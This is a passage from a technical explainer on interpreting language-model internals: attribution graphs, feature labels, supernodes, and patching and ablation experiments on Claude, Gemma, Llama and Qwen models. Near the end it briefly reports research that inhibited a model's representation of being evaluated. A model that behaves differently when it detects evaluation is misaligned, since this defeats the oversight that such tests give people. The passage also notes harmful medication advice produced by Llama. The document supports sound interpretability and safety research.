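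A trace includes claims about both a feature's inputs and its outputs. Texts that activate the Texas feature are good evidence for the claim that the word "Dallas" activated it, but they are no evidence that the feature raised the logit of "Austin". A causal claim about the prediction needs a description of what the feature does to later features or to the output.

The tokens read from a feature's decoder vector aren't quite enough either, because the feature may not have the effect they suggest. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features by how well their measured effect on the output matches the tokens their decoder vectors point towards. Leaving out low-scoring features made steering produce more text about the intended concept, even in the later layers of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, where decoder tokens should be most reliable. Some features, such as those that track position in the text,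 have effects that no list of tokens describes well.

Text-based labels are also limited by which texts the researchers searched. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features from Gemma-2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", meaning that no text in its sample activated them. They activated 62 percent of the residual stream features and 9.1 percent of the MLP features with prompts based on the features' output tokens. Most successful prompts contained only a start marker and one token.

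### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In arithmetic, researchers can test a feature on every prompt of a given form instead of a sample. To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues examined features on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with both numbers between 0 and 99. They plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign on a grid, with one axis for each number. For this task, the plot fully describes when the feature is active.

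The shape of a plot shows what its feature responds to. A feature that depends only on the first number produces stripes parallel to one axis. A feature that depends on the sum produces diagonal stripes, because all pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A regular grid of points means the feature depends on the last digits of both numbers.

In the graph for 36+59, information about the two numbers takes several parallel paths:

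- On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, where the underscore stands for any preceding digits. This feature activates others for sums ending in 5.
- On the magnitude paths, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate features for approximate sums, such as "about 92". One path is more precise than the other.

The paths combine in features for sums ending in 95 and in the output. Together they determine the answer because 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the very last layers.

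Features like "_6 + _9", which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, are necessary because of how a single feature combines its inputs. Suppose a feature reads both numbers directly. Its input before the threshold is then a constant plus one part that depends on $a$ and another that depends on $b$:

$$h(a,b)=u(a)+v(b)+c$$

It follows that

$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on both 1+4 and 2+3, so its input would have to exceed its threshold in both cases. If each number contributes separately to that input, the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4 add up to the same total as those for 1+4 and 2+3. At least one of them must then exceed the threshold too, so the feature would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4. No feature can therefore detect a sum in one step without intermediate features that each detect certain combinations of numbers.

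To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features' activations, an intervention explained in the next section. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 also suppressed the "_6 + _9" feature and the features for sums ending in 5 and 95, but left the "about 92" features mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as would be expected if it kept the approximate size and took the last digit from 9+9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6+6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The evidence for separate paths is stronger, because suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the magnitude path but not the last-digit path.

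### Wrong labels in an easy case

Ameisen and colleagues had first tried to label these features from ordinary text, and they report numerous mistakes. In one case, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of the numbers that followed it in the examples. The mistake is easy to make because such sums always end in 5. The feature also directly promotes outputs ending in 5, so "promotes numbers ending in 5" would have described its output correctly. But the label was wrong about its input. A feature for sums ending in 5 would be active on 37+58, which equals 95, but the "_6 + _9" feature isn't.

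The wrong label would make the model appear to have computed the last digit of the answer one step too early, and the trace would omit the step that combines the two digits. Ameisen and colleagues also mixed up features that represent approximate sums at different levels of precision. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were common in their texts. They expect labels to be much less accurate for subjects like refusals, where dozens of features differ only slightly and nobody can plot every possible input.

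### Grouping features into supernodes

Many features in a graph seem to do the same job, so Ameisen and colleagues group them into supernodes, which their simplified diagrams show as boxes. The three "Digital" features in the acronym example form one supernode, because for this prompt it only matters that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to affect later features in the same direction.

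To draw an arrow from one box to another, they average the share of input that each feature in the target box receives from the source box. Features that get most of their input from inside their own box count for less. In an invented example, one target feature gets 0.6 of its input from the source box and the rest from other boxes. Another gets 0.2 from the source box and 0.8 from the first feature. The outside shares are 1 and 0.2, which serve as weights:

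$$\frac{1\times0.6+0.2\times0.2}{1+0.2}\approx0.53$$

A plain average would be 0.4. Weighting makes the arrow reflect what starts activity in the box more than what passes it along inside.

The analyst has a lot of freedom in grouping features into boxes. Ameisen and colleagues group them by activating text, effect on the output or connections, depending on the claim they want to make. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one box combines features for "Michael", for the full name, for other celebrities, and for both Jordan and unrelated concepts. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups are, leaving readers to judge. They omit features they consider necessary but boring from their diagrams, such as those for recognising a maths problem.

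The freedom to choose which features go in each box can make an explanation look neater than the graph behind it. Someone who expects a "Texas" step can put everything related to Texas in one box, including features that have little influence or play other roles. The size of a box also affects the results of experiments. In the acronym example, "say D_" contains six features and "say _A" only one. Partly because of this difference, reversing the sign of "say _A" had little effect on the output, and an intervention five times as strong was needed for a clear effect. A published diagram should therefore list the features in each box.

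### Features that are too narrow, or have holes

Supernodes are necessary partly because of feature splitting, in which a dictionary contains many narrow features where a reader would expect one. For example, each relevant feature was active on only some of the twelve "during" prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found that features became less general as they made the dictionary larger. Each narrow feature may represent something real, such as a particular kind of context that calls for "during", but then the label "say 'during'" is too broad for it.

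In a trace, splitting divides the influence of one step among several nodes. If a single feature would have an influence of 0.2, five narrower ones might have 0.04 each. Pruning ranks nodes individually, so it could remove all five even though the step matters. Splitting is also one reason graphs from different prompts are hard to merge. A smaller dictionary reduces splitting but explains less of the model's activity.

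Feature absorption stops a general feature from activating on some specific examples of its concept. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities that is not active on New York or Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose a vector $g$ represents "U.S. city" and $n$ represents what is specific to New York. With separate features for $g$ and $n$, the dictionary needs two active features to reconstruct $g+n$. If the New York feature's decoder vector is $g+n$, one active feature gives an equally good reconstruction. Training therefore favours a New York feature that includes the general concept, and the "U.S. city" feature stays at zero on New York.

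A trace for a prompt about New York would then have no "U.S. city" node, and a reader might conclude that the model didn't use the fact that New York is a U.S. city. Ablating the general feature would seem to confirm this, because setting a feature to zero has no effect if it is already at zero. But the New York feature's decoder vector still contains that information. The general feature's label is also wrong, but its strongest activating texts don't reveal the error because they show only where the feature is active. Finding the error requires looking for texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

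Ameisen and colleagues think dictionaries need a hierarchy in which general and specific features can coexist. They mention Matryoshka SAEs, which other researchers proposed, as a possible solution.

### Testing a label by prediction

A good label should let someone predict when a feature is active on text they haven't seen. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits the usual automated test of this to Bills and colleagues (2023). In the test, one language model, the explainer, writes a label from examples. A second, the simulator, uses the label to predict the feature's activation at each token of new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

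The score depends heavily on which texts the test includes. Consider the "_6 + _9" feature again, with activations simplified to 0 and 1.

| Prompt | Real activation | Predicted from "_6 + _9" | Predicted from "sum ends in 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16+29 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 42+31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 23+54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 37+58 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the first four prompts, both labels get a correlation score of 1. Adding the fifth lowers the wrong label's score to 0.67. In a large random sample of text, prompts like the fifth may be so rare that they hardly affect the score.

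Arora and colleagues used this method to compare human and automatic labels for eight groups of neurons that researchers had hand-picked from a Llama circuit for the Dallas question. They scored two labels per group, one for the words in the prompt that activate it and one for its effect on the output tokens. For inputs, an expert's labels scored 0.779 on average and a language model's scored 0.774. For outputs, the expert's scored 0.648 and the model's 0.812. The comparison favours the language model because it wrote 20 labels for each group and kept the one with the highest score. Even so, some automatic labels scored much lower than the expert's. For the "say Austin" group, the automatic input label scored 0.437 and the expert's scored 0.665.

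### Trying to prove a label wrong

A more demanding way to test a label is to look for cases where it should fail. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to features that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing activations on worked solutions with those on other text. But worked solutions contain many phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so the comparison can't separate reasoning from its typical wording.

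Ma and colleagues first argue that sparsity favours the wording. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring word and $g$ is random variation spread over $m$ other directions, representing the many ways to express the same reasoning. If the dictionary contains exactly these directions and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of absolute activations, the best code reduces every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. Take $a=b=1$, $m=100$ and $\lambda=0.4$. The word's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. The other coefficients have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, so about 95 percent of them fall below the cutoff of 0.2 and disappear. Real reasoning is presumably not random variation of this kind, and Ma and colleagues present the model only as a motivation for their experiments.

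The researchers ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on reasoning text than on ordinary web text, and kept the top 100 for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they then took a few of the words or short phrases that most activated it and inserted them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the features.

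That range includes effects as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, and Ma and colleagues counted the largest effect across several ways of inserting the words. Across the 14 combinations for their main models, surface words strongly activated between 23 and 66 percent of the features, with an effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

They used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each one, Gemini proposed a pattern that might explain the feature's activity. As counterexamples, it wrote text that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased reasoning texts that had activated the feature. The text without reasoning counted if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if the activation fell below 5 percent of that maximum. After up to ten rounds, Gemini classified none of the 248 as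 real reasoning features. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

This is good evidence that comparing activations on two sets of text is not enough to support a label like "reasoning". The result of zero out of 248 is harder to interpret, because a language model given ten attempts may find a few counterexamples to almost any short label. Running the same procedure on features with uncontroversial labels would show how strict it is. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many features, which their tests of single features can't rule out.

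A wrong label doesn't mean that a feature has no effect. When Ma and colleagues strongly amplified the top three features in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. The questions have four options, so the first two results are worse than guessing, and the intervention probably disrupted the model's answers in general. (The opposite case, a correctly labelled feature with no effect, is the subject of a later section.)

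### Describing whole graphs automatically

Labelling and grouping features by hand takes too long for more than a few graphs, and the results depend on the analyst. An improvement that takes little effort is to measure how strongly every feature in a graph activates on short prompts that vary one concept at a time. For the Dallas prompt, these might mention Dallas without Texas, Texas without Dallas, and capitals of other states. A feature that is always strongest on "Dallas" gets a different label from one that is strongest on "is" just before the name of a capital. The labels are then based on measurements chosen for that graph, though someone still has to choose the concepts.

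*Circuit Insights* (2025) adds information from a feature's weights and the circuit around it to the feature's description, using methods named WeightLens and CircuitLens. Both methods, separately and combined, produced descriptions that scored higher on a metric called Clarity than those based on activations alone. Using the weights also made the descriptions depend less on the size and quality of the text sample.

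Arora and colleagues automate the whole process in ADAG. Their graphs use the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, although the method would also work with features. ADAG uses gradients to compute an input profile and an output profile for each neuron on each prompt. The input profile lists how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile lists how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next tokens. The output profile includes effects that pass through later layers, which a direct comparison with the unembedding matrix would miss.

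These profiles can differ a lot from what the nearby text suggests. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained neuron activations well only in the first three layers. In layer 0, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position more than half the time.

ADAG then groups neurons whose profiles are similar. If $p$ is the similarity of two input profiles and $q$ the similarity of two output profiles, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity on a prompt is

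$$s=\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.3$, this gives $s=0.45$. If two neurons respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions, $q$ and $s$ are both zero, so the neurons are unlikely to end up in the same group. With 64 groups on a set of questions about state capitals, almost no pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 10 to 23 percent for standard clustering methods. But the groups were not sharply separated, scoring 0.19 on a measure where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means overlapping groups. Arora and colleagues also choose the number of groups by hand, so the analyst still has some influence on the result.

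On the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. When Arora and colleagues set a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero, the top answer became "Texas", with 93.4 percent. When they instead set the group "Dallas Texas" to zero, "Austin" fell to 52.7 percent and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 percent. Both results fit the labels. The method produced the groups and labels without human help. Most of the other groups had little effect when set to zero alone.

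The second test was a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give a user dangerous advice about taking leftover pills. Without intervention, 28 percent of the answers were harmful. Setting a group labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised this to 88 percent, which fits the label, although 21 percent of the answers were then incoherent. Ablating another group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", eliminated harmful answers. Arora and colleagues conclude that, despite its label, this group seems to be responsible for following instructions in general.

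## Testing a trace by changing its features

An attribution graph is exact only for the local replacement model, so its account of the original model is a hypothesis. Researchers test this hypothesis by changing a feature inside the original model, running the remaining layers and comparing the result with the graph.

Suppose a graph shows feature A raising feature B, B raising C, and C raising the logit of a token, while feature D raises the same logit by a separate route. If the graph is right, lowering A should lower B and C, make the token less likely, and leave D roughly unchanged. But C might stay active because something missing from the graph supports it, or D might fall too, which would mean the routes aren't separate. The prediction about D is often harder to satisfy, because disturbing a network tends to lower many things at once.

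### Zeroing, reversing and swapping features

With a transcoder that covers one layer, the intervention is a single addition. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, compute the feature activations $z$, replace them with chosen values $z'$, and add the difference to the output of the model's own MLP layer:

$$\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}\,(z'-z)$$

The rest of the output is unchanged. If only feature $i$ changes, from $a_i$ to $M a_i$, the intervention adds $(M-1)\,a_i\,d_i$ to the output. Setting $M=0$ ablates the feature to zero. Setting $M=-1$ removes twice what the feature contributed, so an activation of 4 goes to −4. No text could produce that value, because activations are never negative.

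Ameisen and colleagues use such negative values because zeroing a feature often changes the output too little to be useful. They suspect that their experiments capture only part of a mechanism, even when the feature does play the role shown in the graph. Similar features outside the chosen group presumably still have the same effect, and the part of the activations that no feature explains might too.

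To swap features, a researcher records which features are active on a second prompt with a different concept, then returns to the original prompt, suppresses the old features and adds the new ones. The researcher can make a more specific prediction than with ablation, naming the token that should replace the old one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an academic citation. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, using the same "_6 + _9" feature as in simple addition. The 9 is the last digit of the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

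### Constrained patching

Features in a cross-layer transcoder are harder to change because each one writes to many layers. Subtracting a feature's decoder vector at every layer while the model runs can count the feature's effect twice. For example, the MLP in layer 2 might write 2 units of some concept, which the MLP in layer 3 reads before writing 2 more. A cross-layer feature might represent this as 2 units written to each layer. If we subtract 2 units at layer 2, the model's layer 3 MLP no longer adds its own 2, so subtracting another 2 at layer 3 leaves the total at −2 instead of the intended zero.

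Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They record the original MLP outputs on the prompt, choose a range of layers ending at layer $E$, and calculate the altered outputs in advance:

$$\tilde y^{\ell}=y^{\ell}+(M-1)\,a\,d^{\ell}\qquad\text{for each layer } \ell \text{ in the range}$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the original MLP output and $d^{\ell}$ is the vector that the feature writes to layer $\ell$. The model has to use these values within the range, and the MLP layers after $E$ run normally. In the example, both layers' contributions become zero, as intended.

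The method leaves out whatever the feature writes after layer $E$ and stops the layers inside the range from responding to the change. Extending the range captures more of the feature's output but leaves fewer layers that can respond, so no single range measures the whole effect. The "Analytics" features in the "DAG" example show this trade-off because they work mostly through features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect on the "DAG" logit to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as they moved the end of the range towards the last layer, because the fixed outputs would stop the later features from responding.

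An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features within the range after each change. This includes the responses that constrained patching blocks, but it requires repeatedly encoding and decoding the activations, and errors can build up. It also tests any particular edge less precisely.

Constrained patching makes some results almost certain in advance. If A has an edge of 1.5 to B and we reverse A's sign, B's input falls by about 3, provided the range covers everything A writes before B reads the residual stream. This follows from the decoder and encoder vectors and the fixed attention weights, so it would happen even if the original model worked differently. Even if every box in a published diagram responds as predicted, the method may have guaranteed several of those responses. The effects on C and the output token are the real test, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in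 the model's output as the most important evidence.

### Why attention usually stays fixed

Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention weights at their original values during these experiments. The edges in their graphs describe what passes between positions under those weights. If attention could change, a surprising result might come from a wrong edge or from heads attending to different words, and researchers couldn't tell which from the experiment.

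However, holding attention fixed leaves the tested model partly frozen. A feature that works by directing attention will seem to do little, and a measured effect may be larger or smaller than in normal operation. For a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in French, Lindsey and colleagues found that the "antonym" features seem to affect the "large" features mainly by changing where heads attend. Their graph doesn't show this interaction. Testing it requires either letting attention change or intervening on the attention scores, as Kamath and colleagues did for "Aunt Sally".

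### Two routes to "basketball"

The 18-layer research model gives "basketball" a 65 percent probability of following "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Ameisen and colleagues traced this prediction to two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and leads to features that raise the logits of sports in general, including "basketball" and "football". The other starts at "Michael Jordan" and leads to features for discussions of basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Some groups of features, including the "Michael Jordan" features, also have direct edges to the output that bypass later MLP features.

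If the paths run in parallel, suppressing one should lower the "basketball" logit but have little effect on the other path. If they instead formed a chain, in which the model first detected that the question was about sport and only then used the name, suppressing the first step would also weaken the second.

The result fitted the parallel account. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the logit but only a comparatively small effect on the other group. Suppressing the "basketball discussion" features, which come between the name and the output, also had a large effect.

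Only one direction of the experiment tests whether the paths are separate. "Sport" comes after "Jordan" in the prompt, and attention only carries information forwards, so changes at "sport" can't alter features at "Jordan". The features at "sport" could have depended on the name, but the experiment indicates that they mostly don't. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 65 percent came from each path, because a single strong suppression doesn't measure a path's normal contribution.

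### Replacing Texas with California

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promote "say Austin". Like the graph for Gemma-2 2B, this one contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

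The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. They then set one group at a time to a negative multiple of its original activation.

| Suppressed group | "Texas" features | "Say a capital" features | "Say Austin" features |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | lower | largely unchanged | lower |
| "capital" | largely unchanged | lower | lower |

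The output also changed in ways that make sense. Without the "Dallas" features, the model still produced state capitals, but different ones. Suppressing "say a capital" made it produce something other than a capital.

These results don't distinguish the two-step route from the shortcut, because both start at "Dallas". The swap distinguishes them better. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same question about Oakland, found a matching graph that leads through "California" to "say Sacramento", and recorded the "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and added the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

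This result is strong evidence that the model's later layers use the state to find the capital. Many kinds of damage could make "Austin" less likely, but very few would produce the capital of the inserted state. The California features also had to overcome the shortcut from "Dallas", which was still in the prompt and presumably still favoured "Austin". However, the result doesn't show how much each route contributed to the original answer, because a strong enough California signal could override the shortcut even if the shortcut had contributed most on the unaltered prompt.

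Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for places that aren't U.S. states. These swaps needed larger injections, and the researchers suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had activated.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that predicts one token at a time could improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation.

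In the trace, much of the support for the logit of "rabbit" at the end of the second line comes from features on the newline token between the two lines, which are active before the model has written any of the second line. Features at the "it" of "grab it" activate features for words that rhyme with "it", and these activate features for two candidate final words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features on the newline then promote "say rabbit" features at the last position.

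Lindsey and colleagues first tested whether changing the plan changes the last word. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature that they had found in another poem. They did this at each token in turn, and it affected the final word only at the newline, where the planning features are normally active. The other positions are a useful control because the features and the type of change were the same each time. If the "green" feature simply pushed the model towards "green" wherever it was present, the intervention should have worked at those positions too.

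To test whether the model used the stored rhyme to plan the line, the researchers also traced an earlier word, "like". The "rabbit" features appeared in that graph too and promoted features for comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the wording to lead towards "habit". The model therefore used the intended last word to choose some of the words before it.

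When the researchers had the model rewrite the whole line, the sentence structure changed as well. They then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word in 70 percent of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and Haiku originally continued with a line about the peaceful night. With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the intervention overrode the rhyme required by the prompt. In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

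The 70 percent figure shows that Haiku can write towards a word placed at the newline, but not how often Haiku plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the dictionary may have lacked a feature for the word.

### Planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted something as planning only if the model had an internal representation of a future word that caused it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a context suited to the word (backward planning).

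An experiment with short stories shows why explanations need causal evidence. Researchers trained a probe to predict, from activations at the end of a prompt, which animal would appear in the next sentence. The probe was fairly accurate for some models. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that position with those from another prompt, the model switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10 percent of the time. The activations contained information about the animal, but that information mostly didn't determine which animal the model chose.

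The simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In the graph for the largest model, "accountant" features activate features that promote the word's beginning, and these activate features that promote "an".

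Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. Zeroing these features made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had previously got right. Multiplying the features by five in the "an" cases the models had got wrong made "an" considerably more likely. The second result held even for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which do worse on the task but seem to have a weaker version of the mechanism. Neither intervention had much effect on examples that need "a". Since "a" is the models' default, they can presumably write it without using the planned word.

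The researchers also tested whether the "accountant" feature's decoder vector might point towards "an" and raise its logit directly. They repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. Zeroing the features then did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. The intermediate "say an" features therefore contribute to the effect.

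The model might still be treating "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this possibility with a second task, in which the model subtracts a number of animals and has to write "is" before "1" or "are" before a larger number. The model is less likely to treat "is 1 dog left" as a single unit, and the interventions gave similar results. A third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", largely failed because few planning features were active.

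Rhyming couplets gave a more mixed result. Qwen-3 usually seems to write most of the second line before choosing the rhyming word. Features that represent being near the end of a line then make it attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied these features by five early in the second line, the larger models produced a rhyme more than two words sooner.

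To test for planning, researchers multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added features for another sound at seven times their original activations. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The largest model rhymed ordinary couplets correctly 60 percent of the time, which isn't much higher, so the features control a later word.

Backward planning, in which the model prepares a line for its coming rhyme, was harder to find. If the model had planned this way, the new rhyme should have been more likely after the altered line than after the original. With the intervention still in place, it was equally likely after either line. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a specific upcoming word, and amplifying these in ordinary prose sometimes produced a whole phrase, such as "in the night". Only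 parts of Haiku's planning thus appear in these open models. The difference could come from model size or training, but the experiments also used different dictionaries and measures of success.

### Answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, researchers experimented with attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour before release. The card covers "answer thrashing", in which the model wavers between answers, and presents evidence including that emotion-related features activate during these episodes. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview also lists answer thrashing among observations potentially relevant to welfare.

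When a model switches back and forth between two answers, feature activations can indicate what state it is in, but they don't explain why it wrote one answer at a particular token. To explain that, a researcher would have to trace the logit difference between the two answers at the point where the model switches, then change the features in the trace and see whether it still switches. An emotion-related feature might help cause the switching, or it might respond to text in which the model has already contradicted itself.

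The Opus 4.6 card also describes a different kind of intervention, in which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated and repeated some of its behavioural tests. Unlike a trace, which is used to explain why the model chose one token, this intervention tests how a representation affects behaviour in general.

### What makes a successful test less convincing

Strong steering can make a minor contributor look essential. Suppose a later feature has a threshold of 2 and receives 2 from an earlier feature and 3 from elsewhere. Zeroing the earlier feature leaves an input of 3, so the later feature keeps 60 percent of its activation. Reversing the earlier feature's sign leaves an input of only 1, so the later feature switches off. A reader who saw only the second result might conclude that the later feature depended completely on the earlier one, which supplied two-fifths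 of its input.

Published experiments often use even stronger interventions. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "antonym" features with "synonym" features, they had to add the synonym features at six times their activation on the prompt they came from. The model began to give synonyms at about four times that activation in English, French and Chinese. This consistency is good evidence that the languages share the features, but it doesn't show that the model relies on them at their normal strength, where the swap had no such effect. Researchers should therefore report results for a range of strengths, including ablation.

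In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the steering results of Templeton and colleagues with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Basic steering worked, but the results depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. Success in a single setting is therefore weaker evidence, since nearby settings might fail. This doesn't refute the Claude experiments, which used other models and dictionaries.

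The choice of layers introduces a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several end layers and use the one with the largest effect. If four ranges lower a logit by 0.2, 0.3, 1.9 and 0.4, the reported effect is 1.9. Trying several is reasonable, because a range that ends too early misses part of what the feature writes, and one that ends too late blocks the response. But the largest of several effects will look impressive more often than the effect at an end layer chosen in advance. An unrelated feature used as a control would also have a best end layer, so a fair comparison tries the same ranges on the control and uses its largest effect.

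Most of these experiments also change a whole supernode at once. If suppressing six "Texas" features makes "Austin" less likely, one of them may have caused the whole effect and the other five may be mislabeled. The test therefore supports a claim about the group but not about each feature in it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is "very coarse" for this reason, and because it mostly checks the direction of a change, although the graph also predicts its size.

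A control helps show whether the result is specific to the chosen features. Hanna and Ameisen randomly picked the same number of features from those active on the last word of the prompt and changed them in the same way. Zeroing these random features sometimes harmed performance, but amplifying them did not improve it. Almost any disturbance can make a model worse, so the amplification result is more convincing than the zeroing result.

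This control is still imperfect because it matches the number of features but not their size. Multiplying a feature by five adds four times its activation, so a planning feature with an activation of 8 would increase by 32, while a random feature with an activation of 2 would increase by 8. A better control would use features with similar activations and decoder lengths at the same layer and position, as Liu and Deng did when comparing single features with controls of similar size.

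The best-known Claude cases rely more on specific outcomes than on random controls. General disruption doesn't easily explain why the model says "Sacramento" after a California swap, or why it writes a line that leads sensibly to "green". It more easily explains why "basketball" becomes less likely when the "sport" features are removed, so that case would have been stronger with a comparison to removing a matched random group of features.

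### When the model compensates

A failed test can be misleading too. If ablating a feature barely changes the output, the feature may have done little, or later parts of the model may have made up for its absence, which researchers call self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated during factual recall, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the correct answer. It also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the token that the model currently favours. If an ablation makes that token less favoured, these layers lower its logit less, which offsets part of the drop. Suppose a component adds 3 to a logit and a late MLP responds by subtracting 1. Removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 2.

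In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of one narrow task. Self-repair was common but incomplete. It varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the model overcompensated. They identified two causes of self-repair: a small number of neurons that suppress a token less when its support weakens, and the final normalisation.

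The second cause is normalization, which requires no backup mechanism. Suppose the ablated head contributes 3 to a logit difference and everything else contributes 6, for a total of 9. Removing the head shortens the residual stream vector, so the model divides by a smaller number when it normalizes. If the divisor falls by 10 percent, the remaining 6 grows to about 6.7. The logit difference therefore drops by only 2.3, even though the head contributed 3.

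These experiments removed attention layers or heads, which are much larger than most features, so their figures don't carry over directly, but changing a feature could cause the same kind of compensation. Ameisen and colleagues mention that initially inactive components might respond to a perturbation and dampen its effect. An attribution graph contains only active features, so these components wouldn't appear in it. Kamath and colleagues suspected this kind of compensation among attention heads in the "Aunt Sally" experiment.

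Self-repair occurs when a later component changes its behavior because of the ablation. It differs from the redundancy described earlier, where the second feature already contributes before the first is ablated. Ablating features in pairs helps less with self-repair, because a backup that was inactive on the original prompt is hard to find.

We can measure how much the model compensates by running the ablation twice, first with later components held at their original values and then, as in an ordinary ablation, with them free to respond. Suppose the logit falls by 3 in the first run and by 1 in the second. The feature contributed 3 to the logit on the original prompt, but later components made up for 2 of that when it was removed. The second drop measures how much the prediction depended on the feature. A trace mainly describes how the model produced the prediction, which the first drop measures,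 so a small drop in an ordinary ablation isn't enough reason to remove a feature from the trace.

Constrained patching and fixed attention, both described earlier, can make an effect look larger than it would be in the freely running model. Constrained patching stops MLP layers within the chosen range from compensating, and fixed attention stops heads from getting the information from elsewhere. A researcher who wants to predict what the model will do without a feature should let the MLP layers and attention heads respond, even if the result is harder to compare with the graph.

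## Why an active feature need not be a cause

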